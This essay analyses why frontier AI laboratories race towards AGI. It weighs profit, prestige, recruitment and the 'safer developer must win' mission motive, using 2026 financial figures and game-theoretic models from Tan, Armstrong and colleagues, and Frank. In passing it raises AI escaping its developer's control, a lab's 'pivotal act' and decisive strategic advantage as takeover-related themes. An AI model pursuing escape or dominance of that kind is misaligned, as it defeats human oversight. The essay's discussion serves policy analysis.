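# Prestige, talent recruitment and mission as reasons for racing to build frontier AI

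## What racing is, and what would change if models earned no profit

A few companies, known as frontier laboratories, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and they compete to be first with each advance. Several are openly working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Profit is the obvious explanation for their hurry, since selling access to models brings the leaders tens of billions of dollars a year. They may also be racing for prestige, to attract scarce researchers, or because their founders believe they must build AGI before a less careful laboratory does. It would be clearer how much these other reasons matter if the profit disappeared, and models that anyone can download for free are one way that could happen.

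The main laboratories are:

- OpenAI, in San Francisco, which makes ChatGPT and which Sam Altman runs.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. It makes Claude, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive.
- Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models under Demis Hassabis.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, which has given several of its models away. Mark Zuckerberg controls it.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX and the maker of Grok.
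- DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and publishes its models.
- Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that publishes the Kimi models.

Definitions of AGI vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, AI as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A developer using the first definition can think AGI is close while another, using the second, looks at the same models and thinks it is years away.

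### What counts as racing

A laboratory races when it spends more, or moves faster with less caution, because a rival might reach the same goal first. Most competition between companies is not racing in this sense. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks and, according to Abraham and colleagues, described this as necessary to win the race to AGI. If the staff had worked the same hours to clear a backlog of customer orders, that would have been ordinary business.

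Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, under which an actor is racing only if the wish to reach AGI before others is the main reason for its decisions. They doubted in 2025 that a race was under way by that standard, though they were thinking mainly of governments. The looser definition works better for companies because they rarely do anything for just one reason.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. If neither of two developers races, each gets 3 units of benefit. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) A developer gets more by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0),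 so both race and each gets 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing raises the risk of catastrophe so much that even the likely winner should prefer not to race.

The units in the game could represent any benefit, however. The extra unit that a lone racer gains could be money, fame, first choice of researchers, or the satisfaction of having kept AGI out of worse hands. Without the money, the dilemma would remain if the other benefits were large enough.

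### How a free model removes the margin

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Many hosting companies can then sell access to the same model. None of them paid to train it, and customers have little reason to prefer one host to another, so the hosts undercut each other until the price is just above the cost of chips and electricity. A laboratory with a closed model, which customers can reach only through paid services, has to compete with that price, and can charge only as much extra as customers think the difference in quality is worth. This process ends in commoditisation, where similar models are so widely available that prices fall close to the cost of running them.

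A seller's margin is the price minus the running cost, and it has to repay the cost of training. A hypothetical laboratory spends $2 billion to train a model, which then costs $1 to run per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and laboratories bill by the token). Customers buy 600 million batches of a million tokens before a newer model replaces it.

| Price per million tokens | Margin per million tokens | Total margin | Result after training cost |
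| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 (no close substitute) | $4.00 | $2.4bn | $0.4bn gain |
| $1.50 (a free model is nearly as good) | $0.50 | $0.3bn | $1.7bn loss |
| $1.00 (a free model is just as good) | $0 | $0 | $2.0bn loss |

At $1.50, the laboratory would need nearly seven times as many sales to break even, and at $1.00 it could not break even at any volume. It would still keep selling the model at $1.50, because it has already spent the $2 billion and each sale recovers some of it. But it would no longer have a commercial reason to train the next one.

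### Prices, revenue and margins at the end of 2026

Open-weight models trail closed models in performance by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship. The investment research company Morningstar, also cited by TechCentral.ie, found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of a flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

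Sales have kept growing. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

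More recent figures are for annualised revenue, which can mislead because it is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan. Press reports in September had put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion, mainly because of an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic includes what customers pay through cloud companies such as Amazon, although it pays those companies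 about 16% of that money, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. The two companies' revenues are therefore probably closer than these figures suggest.

Anthropic's margin has grown along with its sales. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. This is consistent with the 97% fall in prices that Morningstar reported, because that figure is for a fixed level of performance and Anthropic's customers move on to better models. Over 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to the listing documents cited in *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO.

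Those customers are paying for the lead. Vercel runs a platform that routes developers' requests among models. Open models handled more than half of the text there in August, up from 13% in April, yet TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money. If a lead lasts about four months and a model earns most of its income while it is new, profit gives companies a reason to hurry.

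Other things may be keeping prices up. Anthropic says it has too little computing capacity to meet demand, and a seller in that position has little need to compete on price. That could change as new data centres open. Customers' habits and their integration of AI tools into their own systems may keep prices up for longer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within a year or so, but that companies that have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their software pipelines will not replace it with a rival that has similar scores.

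Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its computing bill for the half-year on training, research and internal use, compared with $2.38 billion on serving customers. OnlyCFO recalculated the margin by counting half of all research and development as a cost of the current models, and got 55.5%. The newsletter admits that the choice of half is arbitrary. Counting all of it would reduce the margin to roughly a quarter. After other expenses, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

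OpenAI is much further from making a profit. It lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In 2025 it had spent $34 billion and brought in $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

The leading developers still earn a margin on running their models, so asking what they would do without it is partly hypothetical. They have also bet heavily that the margin will last. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending.

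### Motive and means

Developers motivated by prestige want to lead because leading brings status. Being first is a positional good, which means people value it for its rank, and only one competitor can hold it at a time. A free copy of the previous best model therefore does nothing to satisfy the desire to be first.

Recruitment is a more practical motive. A laboratory tries to stay at the frontier because the best researchers want to work at frontier laboratories, and it would fall behind without them. The companies bid against one another for these researchers in 2025.

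The mission motive is the belief that the world will be safer or better off if one's own laboratory builds AGI first. In a message printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* when the company's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei traced Anthropic to a belief that the most powerful technology of the time "should be built for the benefit of humankind". Many people with no wish to build AI would agree, and the belief becomes a reason to race only for someone who also thinks that Anthropic would develop the technology more safely than other laboratories and that the others will not wait.

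Racing to build frontier AI requires both the desire to race and the means, which are money, chips and staff. By Understanding AI's count, the only companies outside banking that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026 were Google and the insurance and investment group Berkshire Hathaway. Google trains frontier models. Berkshire has the cash to try but shows no desire to. A founder with a strong sense of mission but no data centre lacks the means.

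Profit gives a laboratory both a reason to race and money to do it, so the two effects are hard to separate. A laboratory that slows down after losing its profits may still want to race but lack the money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and The Tech Portal puts its commitments due within twelve months at $69.8 billion.

Who controls the spending also matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders who wanted Anthropic to stop spending on frontier AI could not outvote the founders or the trust.

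### Today's margin and the value of AGI

Profit on today's models is also different from the value a laboratory expects from AGI. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion at its opening price on 19 November (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That was about 25 times its annualised revenue, and the company had just reported a quarterly operating loss. Buyers were paying for the future, but part of that future is ordinary growth, with businesses using much more of Claude.

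Some of the racing is tied to profit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi reads the core of the business plan as AI that improves AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

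Abraham and colleagues build this separation into their definition of AGI as a technology whose payoffs differ materially from those of current AI. Their model has two countries, but its logic also applies to companies. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A, and the other, which only adopts it, receives B. The players are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they see in hurrying. This calculation doesn't include the profit margin on chatbot subscriptions, so free models could drive that margin to zero without reducing A.

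They could also reduce A, if open-weight developers matched AGI four months later. The effect would depend on what the first owner could do in those four months. Advocates of racing expect AGI to give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world, in which case four months might be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would secure that advantage.

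The question for each laboratory is therefore whether it would keep spending on frontier models, and at the same pace, if sales only covered the cost of running them. The pace matters because a laboratory might keep training large models out of conviction but release them every two years instead of every few months, since customers would no longer be paying extra for the newest one.

OpenAI's operating costs are about twice its revenue, but this doesn't show that it would keep racing if models earned no profit. Its investors are buying in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and presumably expect a large return. Decisions that people made before any profit was in sight, or that cost them money, are better evidence of motives other than profit.

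## The view that a safer developer must get there first

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains one of the clearest statements of the mission motive. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet builds it, and calls this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if others will build powerful AI anyway, the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than if the field is left to companies that care less about safety. Anyone who believes this has a reason to build frontier models even if the models make no money.

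### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation three years earlier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), much of it about research. It argued that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, in which case researchers could not study them on smaller models. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Anthropic's examples include Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against a set of written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to settle alone. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models could prove it.

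Anthropic believes it has to develop its own models because its research involves retraining models and examining their internal workings, and paying for access to another company's model would not be enough for that.

Anthropic also wants influence, and argues in its constitution that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more say over government policy and industry norms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and the others start competing on safety. He rejects staying out of AI because that would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he also calls building it too fast "reckless".

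None of this requires Anthropic to be first. A lab a few months behind the leader could run most of the experiments Anthropic described in 2023, and Anthropic once acted as if it believed this. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research at first, and released it to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Being first matters much more if the first AGI lets its developer decide what happens next, or if the first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from. CA23, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic now acts on this stronger view (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers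 intend. It would then let AI rapidly improve AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI.

### Similar claims from other laboratories

In emails exchanged between 2015 and 2018, OpenAI's founders worried that Google would reach AGI first. The company later responded to this kind of worry with an unusual promise in its charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

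According to the finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Musk launched xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" because he thought OpenAI and Google were building misaligned systems. Tan groups Musk with Amodei and with Altman, who has argued that AGI under American democratic leadership is the only protection against an authoritarian version. In Tan's reading, all three justify going faster by believing that they are better at safety.

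This fits Amodei better than Musk or Altman, who are at least partly claiming that their AI would have better values or better owners. That is a different advantage from a lower chance of an accident, because an AI could be truthful, or belong to a democracy, and still escape its developer's control.

Safe Superintelligence made the most direct claim about accidents. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company in June 2024, a month after he and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and OpenAI disbanded the team they had led, which was responsible for keeping future AGI safe. The founders said that having no earlier products would free them from commercial pressure. Anthropic, by contrast, treats sales as a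 way to fund its mission.

### What has to be true

The argument fails if AGI is not coming anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. He and Anthropic could both be right, because he is considering what governments could do and Anthropic is considering what it could achieve by withdrawing alone. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but it is betting that the world will not become one in time.

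A lead in 2026 is also worth little if AGI is decades away. Amodei acknowledged in a January 2026 essay that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. Zvi replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei should be especially ready to be wrong about this, since he expects faster progress than most other forecasters.

Developers must also differ in how careful they are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to people who treat those odds as fixed, like the odds in a throw of dice. It would be surprising if every company did these things equally well. Even CA23 considers Anthropic's current models plainly better behaved than OpenAI's. But good behaviour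 in today's models is weak evidence about who could control AGI, because AGI might fail in ways that no current model can.

Finally, the safer developer must be able to do something useful with its lead. It could spend the time on safety research, but CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters. It could also influence rivals and governments, though a place near the front may be enough for that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral case for racing requires one's own victory to be much better for the world than a rival's.

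### Tan's model of the race

Tan models these ideas as a game between a leader, which deploys AGI first, and a follower. He designed the game for two countries but illustrates its "saviour" version with the heads of laboratories.

AGI is worth V and costs I to build and deploy. It turns out safe with probability p. If it doesn't, there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whichever of them caused it. S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

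Leader: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Follower: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

Tan thinks the winner would take nearly everything, so he usually sets S to zero. If both players are equally safe, the gain from leading instead of following is then p × V − I. The catastrophe drops out because the follower suffers it as much as the leader does.

Suppose I is 100, V is 2,000 and D is 10,000 (the units are arbitrary), and each player has an 80% chance of building AGI safely. The leader expects 1,600 from the prize, minus 2,000 for the risk of catastrophe and 100 for the cost, a net loss of 500. The follower expects to lose 2,000 from the same risk. Each player would prefer that nobody deployed AGI, but if somebody is going to deploy it, each would rather be first.

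Tan calls the range of values of V where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 125, where leading becomes better than following, to 2,625, where deploying AGI becomes worthwhile in itself. A larger D raises the upper limit without changing the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

Now suppose one developer still gives itself an 80% chance but gives its rival only 70%. Following looks worse to it than before, an expected loss of 3,000 instead of 2,000. Its gain from leading is:

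p_self × V − I + D × (p_self − p_rival)

This comes to 1,600 − 100 + 1,000, or 2,500. Tan calls the 1,000 the saviour premium, which is the extra gain a developer sees in going first because it thinks it is safer than its rival.

The premium grows with D. In this model, a developer that thinks itself safer has more reason to hurry the more it fears catastrophe, so the people most frightened of AGI can have the strongest reason to build it. When both sides are equally safe, fear of catastrophe makes no difference to the choice between leading and following.

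The premium also doesn't depend on V. If AGI earned its developer nothing, the gain from leading would still be 1,000 − 100, or 900. With these costs, a developer that believed it was safer by more than one percentage point would keep racing without profit, as long as someone provided the 100.

### Sharing the prize

As one remedy, Tan borrows the idea of a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits of AGI once someone has built it. If two equally safe players split the prize equally, leading brings no extra reward but still costs I, so neither rushes.

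Tan does the sharing calculation only for players that are equally safe. The following extension uses his payoffs but is not in his paper. With S at one half and different safety beliefs, a developer compares:

Leading: p_self × V/2 − (1 − p_self) × D − I

Following: p_rival × V/2 − (1 − p_rival) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives (V/2) × (p_self − p_rival) + D × (p_self − p_rival) − I. The developer therefore races when:

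(D + V/2) × (p_self − p_rival) > I

With the same numbers as before, D + V/2 is 11,000 and I is 100.

| Believed safety advantage | Benefit of leading before cost | Benefit after cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 110 | 10 | The race continues |
| Half a percentage point | 55 | −45 | The race stops |
| None | 0 | −100 | The race stops |

The switch comes at about 0.91 percentage points. Nobody can measure the safety of an AGI that doesn't exist to within a percentage point, so the outcome would depend on how safe each laboratory believed itself to be.

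Of the 11,000, 10,000 comes from the catastrophe and 1,000 from the prize. If free models reduced V to zero, the advantage needed to keep racing would only rise from 0.91 of a point to one point. This small change depends on the catastrophe being very large compared with the cost of AGI. If D were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the developer would need an advantage of five points with a shared prize and ten points with no prize.

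### If the rival might hold back

In Tan's game, somebody always deploys. The game starts with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts it with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which the players decide before the race starts and can settle on mutual restraint.

Relaxing that assumption again goes beyond Tan's paper. Suppose the developer gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 70%, with no sharing, and q is the probability that the rival deploys AGI if this developer holds back. Racing is worth −500, as before. Holding back is worth −3,000 × q, because nothing is lost if the rival holds back too. Racing is better if q is above one in six.

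Without the prize, racing is worth −2,100 and is better only if q is above 70%. The prospect of profit can therefore persuade a developer to race even if it has only a modest chance of being beaten, whereas without that prospect it would have to be fairly sure that its rival will go ahead regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a developer's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

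### Making others hurry

A new laboratory can make AGI more dangerous even if it really is safer than the others. Tan assumes that the chance of safe AGI rises with the time that developers spend on safety research before deployment:

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here t is the time in years and λ is how quickly the research pays off. Suppose a single developer with a λ of 0.2 would deploy AGI after eight years, with about an 80% chance of doing so safely. A more careful developer, with a λ of 0.25, then enters and wins, but the competition brings deployment forward to six years. Its chance of deploying safely is about 78%.

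The world was safer before the newcomer entered. In the sixth year, however, the newcomer sees that its rival has only a 70% chance of safety and concludes that it was right to enter. Tan's saviour premium compares the two developers once both are racing, so it leaves out the safety lost when the newcomer entered.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who published notes on *Core views*, was unpersuaded, finding no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

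In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. It is hard to verify what impression the leaders gave, but these releases do contrast with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022.

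Defenders can also cite 2022, when Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a rush of investment while Claude was still unavailable to the public. Defenders also argue that Anthropic influences its competitors for the better. CA23 opposes the company's strategy but says Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Settling the matter would require knowing how much Anthropic sped up its rivals and how much more careful it made them, and the two effects are difficult to measure against each other.

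The same problem arises between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American push for it could provoke China into racing. If so, an American laboratory that cites Chinese competition to justify its speed could help cause that competition.

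### Fear of the wrong winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can skimp on safety to go faster. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins. The less care that team took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" uses a parameter called enmity, written e, for how much a team minds a rival's success. A team scores 1 if it builds safe AI itself, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

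Suppose a rival's AI has a 90% chance of being safe. A team with no enmity values the rival's victory at 0.9, and would rather win itself only if its own AI were at least that safe. A team with an enmity of 0.5 values the rival's victory at only 0.45. It would rather win with an AI that had a 50% chance of causing disaster than let the rival win with one that had a 10% chance.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger rises with enmity between teams, with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about one another's capabilities. Felstead cites the finding about enmity in arguing that laboratories should collaborate on safety.

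Enmity and the saviour premium can both come from a sense of mission, but they affect safety differently. A developer worried only about accidents has no reason to take more risk than its rival would, but one that fears what the rival would do with a perfectly safe AGI does. Amodei's warning about authoritarian powers partly reflects this second fear, so even a laboratory with a sincere mission could cut more corners on safety to beat a Chinese competitor than to beat a careful American one.

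### Several laboratories that each think they are safest

Only one laboratory can be the safest. If five of them race because each believes that it is, at least four are mistaken.

The unilateralist's curse makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave this name to situations in which each member of a group can take an action alone and must judge whether it is wise. Even if most members judge correctly, the one with the most favourable view may go ahead. If each of five laboratories has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging itself the safest, the chance that at least one does so is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten laboratories, it would be about 89%.

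The errors probably aren't independent, since the laboratories hire from the same pool and read the same research. If the laboratories tended to be right or wrong together, the chance of at least one mistake would be closer to 20%, but several laboratories would then make the mistake together.

Tan's result about fear and speed describes a different problem from the curse, although he presents it as a formal version of it. The curse can arise whenever people judge differently and each is free to act alone, even if they are not especially frightened. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that someone in this position should give weight to what the others think and be reluctant to act alone. For an AI company, that would mean asking whether outsiders and competitors agree that it is the safest.

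A defender of the mission argument can avoid part of this objection by making a weaker claim. Four laboratories could all be right that they are safer than a reckless fifth. That would justify trying to stay ahead of the fifth, but it would give the four no reason to race one another, and cooperating could leave them more time for safety work.

### A convenient belief

The belief that one is safer than one's rivals is also very convenient for someone who wants to build AGI. The news site Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay partly as a "positioning statement", in which he warned about a gold rush that he was helping to lead and presented Anthropic as the company that worried about it. Karpf noted that Amodei was calling for a slower pace when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Matuschak complained more generally in his notes that founders, funders and employees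 would all have strong incentives to speed up, and that Anthropic had not explained why it would resist those incentives.

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that working on AI might have biased it toward expecting rapid progress. This is a smaller admission than saying it might be wrong to consider itself safer than other developers.

None of this makes the belief false, and a careful developer would hold it too. A company's actions when the belief conflicts with its interests are better evidence of how careful it is. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if controlling very capable AI proved essentially impossible, its job would be to sound the alarm and help stop development, and that it should act as if this might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. In 2026 it weakened its own pledge to pause, while Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

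In Tan's formula, the saviour premium becomes negative if a developer decides that its rival is the safer one. Suppose the developer gives itself a 70% chance of safety and its rival 80%. With a prize of 2,000 going entirely to the winner, its gain from leading is 1,400 − 100 − 1,000 = 300, so it keeps racing even though it expects to make the world less safe. With no prize, the gain is −1,100, and it does better to let the rival go first, as OpenAI promised to do in its charter.

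## The view that being first is its own reward

A developer that wants to go down in history for building AGI cannot let a rival build it first, however safe the rival is. It also has less to fear from free models than a developer that mainly wants sales, because running a copy of a model doesn't earn anyone credit for inventing it.

### Credit as property

Scientists have competed for this kind of credit for centuries, usually with nothing to sell. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1957 that a scientist's only property right in a result is other people's recognition of their part in it. One of their examples is the dispute between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over who invented calculus, which both men could use no matter who got the credit.

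*Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) distinguishes scientists, who want to add to public knowledge, from technologists, who want the income that a private owner can earn from a discovery. A frontier laboratory employs scientists, technologists and people with both motives.

In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) use this distinction to explain why science rewards priority, meaning being first to make and publish a discovery. Nobody can observe how hard a scientist works, so science rewards success instead of effort. It usually gives nothing to the runners-up, because they could copy the winner's result and claim to have reached it independently. Rewarding priority also encourages scientists to publish, since they get credit only by giving up exclusive possession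 of what they know.

An open-weight developer makes a similar exchange. DeepSeek can publish a model, lose the hosting business to cheaper competitors and still get credit for training it. Publishing the model may also help it hire. A developer of closed models seeks credit by publishing test scores while keeping the model to itself.

The desire for credit can conflict with the desire for profit. Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months. According to Barba Navaretti and colleagues, the company wanted to understand the device better before applying for patents, while its inventors wanted to publish and establish that they were first. Secrecy was valuable because other groups were close behind. According to one estimate, about 25 organisations could have made a transistor just from knowing it was possible.

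A laboratory interested only in sales has a reason to keep quiet about a breakthrough until it has a product, while one that wants credit has a reason to announce it immediately. But a laboratory that needs to impress investors also has a reason to announce immediately, so doing so isn't enough to show that a laboratory wants credit.

### Why people overspend on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in 1976. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) explains the idea with two choices. In the first, people can have a 4,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 2,000. Most say they would take the smaller house. In the second, they can have four weeks' holiday while everyone else has six, or two weeks while everyone else has one. Most say they would take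 the four weeks. They care more about how their house compares with other people's than about how their holiday does.

Frank argues that this difference causes an arms race. Each household spends more on its house to get ahead, but the others do the same. They all end up with bigger houses and too little holiday, and their ranking barely changes. If people cared equally about their position in both, they would lose as much standing from a shorter holiday as they gained from a bigger house, so they would have no reason to escalate.

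Laboratories face a similar problem if outsiders rank them closely on capability but hardly at all on safety. By Frank's reasoning, a safety ranking that mattered as much as the capability ranking would weaken the race, because a laboratory that rushed would lose standing on safety as it gained standing on capability.

### How much racing prestige would pay for

Economists have a standard model of spending in a contest. Suppose n equal laboratories compete for a prize that each of them values at P, and each laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one laboratory spends x and all of them together spend X, its expected gain is:

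P × x/X − x

It keeps adding money until another dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. When the rivals are equal, each reaches that point at P(n − 1)/n², so their total spending is:

P(n − 1)/n

With four laboratories and a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 6.25. If all four cut their spending by 90%, their chances would stay the same and each one's expected net gain would rise to about 23. But any one of them could then do better by outspending the others, as in Frank's arms race.

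Now suppose that 90 of the 100 comes from sales and 10 from prestige, and that free models eliminate the commercial part.

| What first place brings | Value of the prize | Spending per laboratory | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and prestige | 100 | 18.75 | 75 |
| Prestige only | 10 | 1.875 | 7.5 |
| Half the prestige, if the rest depended on sales | 5 | about 0.94 | 3.75 |

In the model, removing 90% of the prize removes 90% of the spending. The split between 90 and 10 is only an illustration. Whatever the true figures are, the model implies that prestige alone can sustain a race, and that the size of the race depends on how much someone will pay for rank.

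The second row is based on the assumption that prestige survives the loss of market leadership, which may be too optimistic. Much of OpenAI's fame comes from the number of people who use ChatGPT. If those users moved to a free model on another company's website, OpenAI might keep the respect of researchers but would lose much of its public standing. However, a laboratory that published its best work could become better known among scientists after it gave up on sales.

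The basic model also assumes that a laboratory can compete on any budget, but building a frontier AI system has a minimum cost. Suppose each laboratory must pay 2 to take part. With the full prize, all four can easily afford it. With prestige alone, each of the four would expect to gain only 0.625 before paying the 2, so some would drop out. Two could stay, because each would then expect to gain 2.5 before paying. If taking part cost 3, even two would be too many, and a single laboratory could hold first place without racing.

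One founder with an unusual desire to be first would not be enough to sustain a large race. If that founder values first place at 40 and the only rival values it at 10, the founder spends 6.4 and the rival 1.6, because the founder has little reason to spend more against such weak competition. Two founders who each valued first place at 40 would spend 20 in total.

### What scientists do when they race for credit

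Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most have little to sell at the end of a project, but recognition helps them win grants and promotions, so even they aren't competing purely for honour. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures, to study how this competition affects the biologists' work.

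They used facts available before each project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers also finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took about 1.8 years. The results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experiment could pick out.

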